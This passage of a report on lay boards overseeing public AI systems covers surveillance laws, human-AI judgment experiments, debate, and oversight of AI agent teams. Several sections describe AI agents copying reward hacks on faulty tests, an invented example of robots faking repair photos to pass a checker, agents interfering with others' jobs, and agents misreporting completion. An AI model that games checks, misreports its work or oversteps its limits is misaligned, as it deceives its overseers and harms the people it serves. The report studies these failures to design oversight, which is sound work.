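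Oakland's plate-reader vote is a harder case for the theory. The law required the council to consider the commission's recorded refusal before voting, and the council approved the contract anyway. Amsterdam's own history of Smart Check also records that the Participation Council told the city to stop. In both cities, elected or appointed officials overrode the recorded refusal.

### Emergency exceptions

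Surveillance laws usually let the police act without approval in emergencies ("exigent circumstances"). Pandey and Saxena say that organisers in Oakland and Detroit saw this exception as a loophole. For Oakland they cite Irani and Alexander's essay, which is mainly about San Diego and does not mention the exception.

The objection they quote is Petty's, about Detroit's 2021 surveillance law. Petty told BridgeDetroit, a local newsroom, that the police could define the term themselves and that the council could approve extensions in closed session. BridgeDetroit also reported that the law does not define the term.

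Oakland's law lets the police use surveillance technology without prior approval in an emergency. They must believe in good faith that the emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury, or an imminent threat to evidence about a death or serious injury. They must stop using the technology when the emergency ends, report to the commission at its next meeting, and return any borrowed equipment within seven days unless the council approves it or grants an extension. A separate exception covers events that attract at least 10,000 people. The police have reported at least some emergency uses, since the commission's September 2020 agenda includes their reports.

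The police still judge for themselves whether there is an emergency, and they can stretch the definition. San Diego's law also has an exception for emergencies. In a lawsuit reported by Castañares, three privacy advocates, including Irani, say that the police invoked this exception for the city's Pride parade and Comic-Con without showing any imminent threat.

### Four conditions, and what they achieved

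Pandey and Saxena conclude that Oakland partly escaped the trap because of four conditions:

- The law gave the city a binding way to refuse a technology before any particular proposal came up.
- The reviewing body was outside the police department and legally independent of it.
- The department had to show that its technology was worth having, so residents did not have to prove that it was harmful.
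- The department had to account for the technology every year.

Detroit's experience gives some support for requiring an outside body. The test in the City of Detroit's *CIOGS Surveillance Technology Process Outline* (2025) is stricter than Oakland's in one respect, because the council must also find that the technology will not have a disparate impact on any community. Yet two years after Detroit's law passed, BridgeDetroit reported that the law had largely failed to create oversight, and advocates blamed loopholes and a lack of data. According to Pandey and Saxena, Detroit's advisory board sat inside the institution it was supposed to oversee.

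Three American cases can't show which of the four conditions matters most, since Oakland had all of them together. All three places also had well-organised opposition. Pandey and Saxena acknowledge that they have not tested their theory where opposition groups are weaker, and that other researchers should check their coding with more readers and documents. They say a single project in which residents gained real control over a public AI system through good design alone, without outside legal authority, would prove them wrong, but they found none.

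Their Oakland documents end in 2024, before the fight over the Flock contract. All four conditions were in place when the council voted in December 2025, but only the council, not the commission, could issue a binding refusal. Residents got a public hearing, a formal recommendation in their favor and tighter terms, but not the refusal they wanted. San Diego's residents got a refusal eleven months later, under a law that their council had already cut back.

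## Experiments on whether non-experts can catch an AI's mistakes

Oakland's commissioners have a legal right to read what the police report about their cameras, but they may not notice what is wrong with a report. Researchers have tested whether people can spot such problems, mostly by asking them about single decisions. The researchers choose cases with known outcomes so they can count how often people answer correctly, with and without help.

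### Lay people with a risk score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 Americans to predict whether defendants would be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read 25 short profiles of real defendants and estimated the risk on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10. Just over half also saw a prediction from a statistical model that Green and Chen had built to resemble the ones American courts use.

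Each prediction earned a score:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome was 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not, so a participant who put the risk at 50 percent earned 0.75 either way.

| | People alone | People who saw the model's prediction | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False alarms, as a share of defendants who kept the terms | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

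Seeing the model's prediction helped, but 64 percent of the people who saw it still scored lower than the model and would have done better by copying it.

The task was also very hard. About 30 percent of the released defendants in the larger data set broke the terms of their release. If the same was true of the 500 in the experiment, someone who answered 30 percent every time without reading anything would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the people who read the profiles and saw the prediction, and not much less than the model.

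Participants could not judge their own performance or the model's. The more confident they were, the worse their predictions were. Their ratings of the model's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to how accurate or fair it had been on their 25 cases.

The fairness result is weaker evidence against lay people than it seems. About 18 of the 25 defendants would have kept the terms, and the model wrongly flagged about 10 percent of such people, so a typical participant saw about two false alarms. Even an expert who knew every outcome could not use two errors to compare the model's treatment of Black and white defendants.

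The model also influenced participants more for Black defendants than for white ones when it rated a defendant as riskier than unaided people did. Green and Chen measured this influence on a scale from 0, where people ignored the prediction, to 1, where they adopted it in full. It was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. The model did not use race, but the profiles participants saw did include it. A board that audited only the model would miss this bias because it arose when people used the predictions.

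### Caseworkers who overruled a score

Child welfare caseworkers in Allegheny County had more success with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families from 1 to 20. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the caseworkers' decisions between 2016 and 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool rated as high risk. That policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, compared with 9 points under the caseworkers' decisions.

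The county then sent the researchers better data, and they reran the analysis. These are the corrected figures from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*:

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (imaginary policy) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
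| Caseworkers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main finding held, but the first row shows that the caseworkers already had a gap of about 8 points before they had the tool. They kept the tool from widening that gap but hardly narrowed it.

The correction also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0 percent of the time and the caseworkers 46.5 percent. In the corrected analysis, the caseworkers were right 50.4 percent of the time and the tool 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues now think that neither result settles who is more accurate. A smaller gap between groups is also not always fairer, because if children in one group face more danger, investigating both groups at the same rate would leave more of that group unprotected.

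Cheng and colleagues also watched the caseworkers at work. One family scored 20, the maximum, after a long history with county agencies. The caseworker wanted to close the case because the child was already in custody and a visit would achieve nothing. In another case, a caller accused a mother of withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, but the score was low. The caseworker planned to overrule the tool, which did not use what the caller had said. When caseworkers were unsure, they asked colleagues at the next desk.

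Caseworkers faced a harsher test when a technical fault temporarily made the county's database return zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so they saw incorrect scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15. Caseworkers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30 percent of the others. They were worse at recognising scores that were too high, and clearly recognised such errors only at the top of the scale.

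Yet the caseworkers apparently did not discover that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the caseworkers might have noticed if the screen had shown the inputs as well as the score. Correcting one family's case did not reveal that many scores were wrong for the same reason. A monthly count of how often caseworkers overruled the tool, which a board could read in a minute, might have prompted somebody to investigate.

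The caseworkers had more training than Green and Chen's participants, but they also had more information, which may matter as much. The participants' profiles contained the model's five inputs plus race and gender, so they had little useful knowledge that the model lacked. The caseworkers knew what the caller had alleged and could open the county's records. Many had also made these decisions before the score existed. Neither study can separate the effect of training from that of information, because no lay people in either study saw the caseworkers' files. Stanford's residents had similar inside knowledge when they spotted the fault in the vaccine list.

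*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial, provides the strongest evidence that people can improve on a score. Teams of about five child protection workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score much like Allegheny's. Children in that set had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not just pick the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool reduced the need to search old records and left more time to consider what had recently changed in a family.

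These teams worked like a small board, but their members were professionals who investigate families. The trial is also part of a research programme that one of the tool's developers helps lead, although the researchers registered their plan in advance and used hospital records that the child protection agency did not control.

### Bad advice and missing advice

Automation bias takes two forms. People may act on a machine's bad advice, or they may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

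People sometimes trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified something, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. That comparison depends partly on how often the AI was right, since an AI that is usually right gives people more correct advice to reject.

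The experiment tested only the first form of automation bias. A board that reads a department's list of problems is more exposed to the second, because the list may leave out the most serious problem. Allegheny's caseworkers avoided many such omissions by investigating about 30 percent of the families with the lowest displayed scores. They could do this because they had information about the families besides the score.

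The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a board member can approve a system by raising a hand but must write two pages to object, the board will probably approve too much.

One possible remedy is to warn people that an AI is biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 non-experts decide whether to grant parole in cases based on real criminal records. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's advice, and 32 with advice and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers simulated the advice and the charts, and made the advice right exactly half the time.

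Participants were right about 60 percent of the time in all three conditions. They would have been right 50 percent of the time if they had followed the advice blindly, so the useless advice did them little harm.

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer. They measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates. The difference averaged 27 points when people decided alone, 17 with advice and 11 with the charts. But participants judged four candidates of each race when deciding alone, eight with advice and sixteen with the charts, and chance alone produces bigger differences when there are fewer cases. An unbiased person who is right 60 percent of the time would show average differences of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions.

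The charts may therefore have had no effect on fairness. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and decided that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but the differences they found are close to what chance would produce. A board could make the same mistake with real data by concluding that a small district treats people less equally than a large one.

### Two AI advisers who disagree

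Some researchers have tried giving people better help through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge who knows less than either picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

Khan and colleagues reported the best-known early success in 2024, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent after a debate. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that when judges had a single AI adviser instead, they did worse if the adviser was stronger.

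Debate has since helped people judge questions on which they already held opinions, though the gain was smaller. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about Covid-19. Those who read a debate improved from 63.2 to 70.1 percent correct, while those who consulted a single adviser, which might argue for the false answer, slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The drop with a single adviser was larger for people who began with mainstream views, from 63.4 to 55.9 percent. A single adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

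*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology. One was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Judges chose between two answers, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain why some groups started below 50 percent.

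| Kind of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser, whom the judge could question | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then a discussion among judges | 52.0% | 62.2% |

Debate clearly moved people toward the right answer, but it is less clear that a single judge ended up more accurate than a coin toss. The percentages imply that 53 of the 92 judges in the second row finished with the right answer. Guessing by coin toss would produce at least that many right answers about 9 percent of the time. The votes are more convincing, although Carro and colleagues calculated them afterwards from individual answers and no panel met to vote.

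Voting magnifies whatever accuracy the members have. If nine board members are each right 57.6 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 68 percent of the time. If they are each right 48.8 percent of the time, as people who had one adviser were, the vote will be right about 47 percent of the time. And if all nine rely on the same misleading summary, their mistakes will not be independent and voting will help much less.

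In Carro's experiment, discussing the debate after reading it did not make judges more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. Yet caseworkers in Allegheny found it useful to consult colleagues, and in Grimon and Mills's trial the score improved equity more in larger teams. The results probably differ because Carro's judges had all read the same debate, while a caseworker's colleague may know something about the family. A board would gain more from discussion if its members read different files before they met.

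After a debate, judges were more often right when they were more confident. When they rated their confidence at 75 out of 100 or higher, 74 percent of their answers were correct, compared with 61 percent of all answers. But in Green and Chen's study, the most confident participants made the worst predictions. A board should check whether its most confident members have been right in the past before giving their views extra weight.

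### Limits of debate and critique

The AI judges in Carro's experiment were far more accurate than the human judges. Five commercial models with no planted beliefs answered 85 to 93 percent of the questions correctly before seeing any debate. For a factual question with a known answer, a board should ask a good model. Human judges are more useful when the model might be hiding something or when the answer depends on values.

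A model that is hiding something may also be good at arguing. Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which AI debaters, trained to win over a weaker AI judge, learned to exploit that judge's errors. People make predictable errors too. The debaters in Carro's own experiment had no information about each judge's beliefs, but a vendor's system might have years of a board's minutes to analyze.

Debate also works best when the judge can check something. In Khan's experiment the debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Suppose two AI systems argue about why the imagined housing system ranked a woman 2,140th. If one says she refused a flat in March, the board needs the record of that offer to check the claim, or it can judge only how well each system argues.

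A simpler method is AI-written critiques, in which one model lists what is wrong with another's work. In a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries, including flaws that human writers had planted to mislead them. In 2024 another OpenAI team found that its critic caught more bugs in computer code than paid human reviewers did, but it also flagged bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

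Those reviewers could read code, but a resident who receives a list of 20 alleged flaws in a housing model, five of them imaginary, may not know which five. The board could still use the list to ask the department 20 specific questions, which the department would have to answer in public.

*Confirmation bias* suggests that it is also hard to give useful help to people who can already see the answer of an AI that is right most of the time. Boards are usually in that position, since most of the decisions they review are sound.

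### What citizens' juries chose

In early 2019, two British citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, considered how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation of an AI's decisions, a question with no correct answer. Each jury had 18 members of the public, who heard evidence for five days. They compared three imaginary AI systems, ranging from an accurate one that could not explain its decisions to a less accurate one that could. They voted separately on each of four uses, which were diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, recruiting staff and dealing with offenders.

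Van der Veer and colleagues published the results in 2021. Jurors preferred accuracy to an explanation in decisions about strokes and kidneys, where they gave more weight to the harm that a wrong decision would do. In recruitment and criminal justice, they valued an explanation as much as accuracy or more, because a rejected job applicant can use it to do better next time and because explanations help others to find bias.

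The history of the British liver scheme gives a reason to doubt the kidney vote, which was also about an allocation decision. The jurors took each system's accuracy as given, but accuracy was disputed for livers. A scheme's designers may report high accuracy for a prediction that stops at five years. Jurors who wanted the most accurate system might then choose one whose aim they would reject if somebody explained it.

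The reliability of a vote also depends on how the question is worded and who the witnesses are. At the Pittsburgh food charity, one staff member's priorities changed with the way the researchers asked about them. If the body that runs a system chooses every witness, the jurors are in much the same position as the people with one AI adviser, and five days of evidence might only make them more confident in a wrong answer. Calling opposing witnesses would be an inexpensive safeguard.

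A considered verdict also doesn't bind anyone. Pandey and Saxena cite a survey of more than 80 papers on participation in AI design, which found that most projects gathered information from the public but gave them no power over the decision.

### From a paid hour to a standing board

Most participants in these experiments had little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The participants in those four were all experts doing a task that suited their work. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. A tenant on a housing board differs from both groups because she cares about the result but has no training. The survey suggests that caring would help, but it cannot show how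 much, because the experts had both training and a reason to care.

Having more time should also help a board. Half of Green and Chen's participants finished within 12 minutes, while a board that meets for years can record its predictions, check them against what happened and learn which of its members to believe. But its members may also come to like the officials who brief them and stop asking awkward questions, a form of capture that a one-hour experiment cannot measure.

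The experiments probably overstate how well board members would judge single files, because researchers give the judge a doubtful case and make about half the answers wrong. In the imagined housing system, only 30 of 3,000 rankings are badly wrong. Suppose that board members with AI help matched the people in Khan's experiment and were right 88 percent of the time about good and bad rankings alike. If they somehow read all 3,000 files, they would catch about 26 of the 30 bad rankings. They would also object to about 356 good ones, so only about 7 percent of their objections would be correct.

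Reviewing only the rankings that people appealed would improve those odds. If a tenth of those rankings were badly wrong, the same board would be right in about 45 percent of its objections. It would also have far fewer files to read, and the people who appealed could tell it things that were not in the files.

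## Teams of AI agents that share out work

People can appeal a decision about them only if they know it was made. A housing applicant gets a place on a list, but a resident whose street stays full of potholes may never learn that a machine sent the repairs elsewhere.

A city could use 40 robots to fill potholes. An AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, would run each robot, and the agents would divide the repairs among themselves. This example is invented, but *The Agentic City*, a Harvard framework for local government from Data-Smart City Solutions, already proposes AI agents that route residents' requests between city agencies.

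### Assigning, claiming and bidding

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its programming tool, describes two ways to share out work among AI agents. A lead agent breaks the work into tasks, then either assigns each task to a teammate or leaves teammates to claim the next free one from a shared list when they finish a task. A lock on the list stops two agents from claiming the same task.

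Agents can also bid for tasks. In the Contract Net Protocol, which Reid Smith introduced in 1980, a manager announces a task, agents make offers, and the manager picks one. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of systems for sending out drones, lists factors that a drone's bid can reflect, including distance, energy, deadline and risk.

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, built an auction in which language models bid for the steps of a problem. Leaving out an adjustment that shrinks small differences between confident agents, the formula is:

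bid = chance of success − *β* × cost

Cost runs from 0 to 1, and the highest bid wins. Two repair robots might bid for the same pothole like this:

| Robot | Chance of a lasting repair | Cost | Bid if *β* = 0.1 | Bid if *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries hot asphalt | 0.95 | 0.8 | **0.87** | 0.55 |
| Carries cold filler | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.68 | **0.60** |

Zhou and colleagues call the first setting "balanced" and the second "cost-efficient". The number *β* sets how much quality the city gives up to save money, so it is part of the city's goal, and residents are as entitled to choose it as an engineer is.

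Language models often overestimate their chance of success, so Zhou and colleagues adjust each agent's stated confidence using results from earlier tasks. The adjustment did little for scientific programming, where the auction solved 44.4 percent of the subproblems and the stronger model alone solved 44.2 percent. They suggest this was because the adjustment was trained on competitive programming. A correction learned on quiet streets might likewise fail on a bus route.

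### Three faults in the repair records

A board that oversaw the robots might see these figures for two neighbourhoods in one month:

| Invented figures | Source | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes reported | Robots' log | 200 | 80 |
| Potholes marked as repaired | Robots' log | 180 | 72 |
| Average wait, shallow pothole | Robots' log | 2 days | 2 days |
| Average wait, deep pothole | Robots' log | 15 days | 15 days |
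| Potholes on the streets | Survey on foot | 220 | 240 |
| Repairs found at 20 sites marked as repaired | Site visits | 20 | 13 |

The log suggests equal treatment, with 90 percent of reported potholes repaired in each neighbourhood.

The designers gave the agents a flawed aim, which was to close as many reports a day as possible. As a result, deep potholes, which can throw a cyclist, wait more than a week longer than shallow ones. Anyone can find this in the log by asking for waiting times by depth.

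The estimate is wrong because the agents use reports to measure damage, and Riverside's residents reported only a third of their potholes. Real cities have this problem too. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) found that reporting rates on 311 lines, which Americans use to report such problems to their city, differ between neighbourhoods in ways associated with socioeconomic status. Statisticians can partly correct for this. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) describes a model of flood reports that allows reporting rates to vary. If a city used it to pick 100 districts for inspection from those without reports, the residents of those districts would match the city's population in race and education more closely than if it used a model that assumes equal reporting. Riverside's board could not discover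 the gap from the log, because the log omits potholes that nobody reported.

Seven of the 20 Riverside repairs never happened, which is the fault in conduct. The robots photographed undamaged road beside the potholes, and the photo-checking software accepted the pictures. If the rest of the log is no more reliable, the robots repaired about 47 of Riverside's 240 potholes, or 20 percent, compared with 82 percent in Hillside.

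### How an accepted cheat spreads

One agent in a team might invent a way to cheat, and the others might copy it from a shared log. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether programming agents copy each other's cheating. Each agent got a problem with one faulty automatic test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. Agents cheated by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

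Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Seven percent of its agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their members' code. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from the rules. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do it. Examples also mattered. In an experiment that controlled what the record contained, adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent in the same model, and from 9 to 86 percent in the older gpt-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

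Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Removing rejected cheats from the record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. None of the code carried a label, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled records, because Vaid did not choose which agents would have cheating neighbours. On the next problem,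 all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting a warning in the team's chat, but timing mattered. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 percent when the cheat had already been marked as accepted.

All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, so the percentages would not apply to pothole repairs. The same mechanism might operate in any team whose members can see what an automatic check has let through.

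### When nobody checks the whole

A team can also fail without cheating, because each agent does its own part and none checks the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, which meant the program had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 a patient.

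The teams favoured saving money more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A city therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

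Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on patient data, notice that it missed cases and try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours. An AI model labelled the behaviours, and the analysis cannot prove that they caused the gap. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

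Several familiar remedies did not reliably help, including having agents review each other's work, giving them a group chat and telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, the specification alone raised the teams' score by 15 points on average, the lead alone by 26 and the two together by 32. The effect of each measure alone varied across models, and even the two together closed only part of the gap for one model on the news task.

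### Separate agents, one shared resource

In another design, each neighbourhood has its own agent, and the agents compete for the same 40 robots. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this kind of arrangement in 77 scenarios where people shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. Either one coordinator served everybody or each person had a separate agent.

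The separate agents did worse overall in all four settings. With a shared computing budget and the ability to message each other, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for a coordinator. Without messages, they achieved 7 percent. Larger teams also left a larger share of agents idle. In teams of four Claude Sonnet 5 agents, 66 percent of agents acted at least once, compared with 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

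Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A board that saw only total repairs might therefore reward a Hillside agent for taking Riverside's robots.

Teams often failed even though the necessary information had reached one of their agents. In the harder clinic scenarios, where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams failed to book some urgent patients in time. In 80 percent of those cases, some agent had every relevant fact by the end. In the group orders, people's special requests nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but it often paid without having read them.

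Different remedies worked in different settings. A lead agent improved the use of the computing budget but hardly helped with group orders. Preventing an agent from paying until it had read its messages fixed 73 percent of failed Opus 5 orders, compared with 46 percent when the orders were just run again. In the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. Separate agents do not necessarily do worse, but somebody has to find the right instruction for each job.

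Agents can also fail as a group because they reason alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups of nine agents left capacity unused after sharing what they knew, in all five models tested. Giving the agents in a group different inputs reduced the loss. If nine robots read that Riverside is short of help, all nine may drive there and leave Hillside with none. Each decision would look sensible in the log, so a reviewer would need a map of all nine robots to see the mistake.

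### What a monthly board would see

Nobody could read everything such a team produces. A team of Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, to run 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once each. That is about 46 million tokens per scenario, although the agents reread much of the same text.

The board may also act too slowly. If the robots checked their shared log every hour, a rise in cheating like the one in Vaid's networks would take three hours, and the board might not meet for another four weeks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that approving every action defeats the purpose of using agents, while reviewing overall patterns comes too late to prevent harms that become clear only afterwards. A month's delay is tolerable for most potholes because the city can still fill them, but the board can't undo a cyclist's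 broken neck. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and attempts to undo an agent's work may also fail when its actions are irreversible.

The board would also depend on records that the agents write. Anthropic acknowledges that agents sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as complete, and that the lead agent may decide the team has finished when it has not. When a teammate submits a plan for approval, the software approves it without the lead reviewing it. A board member who saw "plan approved" in a log could easily assume somebody had read the plan.

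People who can inspect the work itself miss faults too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to supervise a coding agent. Although the researchers warned them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed 28 of 71 faults that the checks had missed. Beginners fixed 17 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. In 79 percent of the failures, participants rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at four or five out of five. Pothole repairs are easier to check than code, because any resident can see whether a hole is still there.

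### What a board could order

A board with enough legal power could order most of the measures that helped, though the city's engineers would have to build some of them.

| Measure | Possible order for the robots | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Fill every pothole deeper than 8 cm within two days, in every neighbourhood | Board |
| Safety lead | Name one agent or employee who can redirect any robot and must check results across the city | City |
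| Early warnings | Send reports of a faulty check to every agent before the software accepts more repairs | Engineers |
| Reading before acting | Stop an agent from moving a robot until it has read the other neighbourhoods' messages | Engineers |

The specification suits a lay board best, because it turns a choice about aims into a rule that residents can check. But in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments an AI manager wrote it, so it is unclear whether one written by residents would work as well. The lead was also an AI agent on the same team. A human lead from outside the dispatch system would be more independent but much slower.

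Vaid also recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, but did not try this. The city could do it by comparing a robot's photographs with footage from buses that later use the street. The board would need no engineers to arrange site visits to a sample of repairs.

Ordering the city to buy a particular model would be riskier. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The board would learn more by having someone plant an accepted cheat in a test version of the city's own system and count how many agents copy it.

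### No trial so far

There appears to be no published trial of a lay board supervising a team of AI agents. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the nearest case, a forum in November 2025 where 503 people in the United States and India discussed how companies should develop and use AI agents. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks, and were open to riskier ones with safeguards such as asking the user before completing an action. They did not review anything an agent had done. The Local Government Association's *People's Panel for AI* describes a panel in Manchester that offers residents training to take part in discussions about AI, which is also different from supervising agents at work.

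Even research on expert supervisors is limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

Repair robots would be a sensible place to start. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical model of how communities might govern AI agents, favours agents whose work affects an identifiable group of people, has serious but reversible consequences, involves real disagreement over what to do, and produces results that somebody can verify. Pothole repair meets all four conditions reasonably well. A city could begin with two neighbourhoods, each with its own board. One board would get only the robots' log, while the other would get the log and site visits. The city could plant some false repairs in both neighbourhoods and count how many each board finds.

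## Tools and powers that let a board find and stop bad allocations

In the imagined pothole trial, one board visits repair sites while the other has only the robots' log. A lay board overseeing a different machine can make a similar check by reading a random sample of that machine's decisions.

### Drawing a random sample

Let *p* be the share of decisions that are bad, *d* the chance that a reader recognises a bad one, and *n* the number of files the board reads. The chance of catching a bad decision in any one file is *pd*, so the chance of catching at least one is

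1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

In the imagined housing system, 1 percent of rankings are badly wrong. The table shows the chance that the nine members find at least one bad ranking if they read 10 or 30 files each. The last column gives the chance after housing staff have removed nine in ten of the bad files.

| Chance a reader recognises a bad ranking (*d*) | 90 files | 270 files | 270 files, after staff remove most bad ones |
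|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 93% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 80% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 56% | 8% |

Training that doubles *d* helps about as much as reading twice as many files. Members should also read different files. If two members read each file, the same effort covers only 135 files, and the board's chance falls from 56 to 50 percent when *d* is 0.3.

If the board reads 270 files and finds no bad rankings, it can be 95 percent confident that at most 1.1 percent of all rankings are bad, assuming its readers never miss one. If they miss 70 percent of bad rankings, that limit rises to 3.7 percent, or about 110 of the month's 3,000 rankings.

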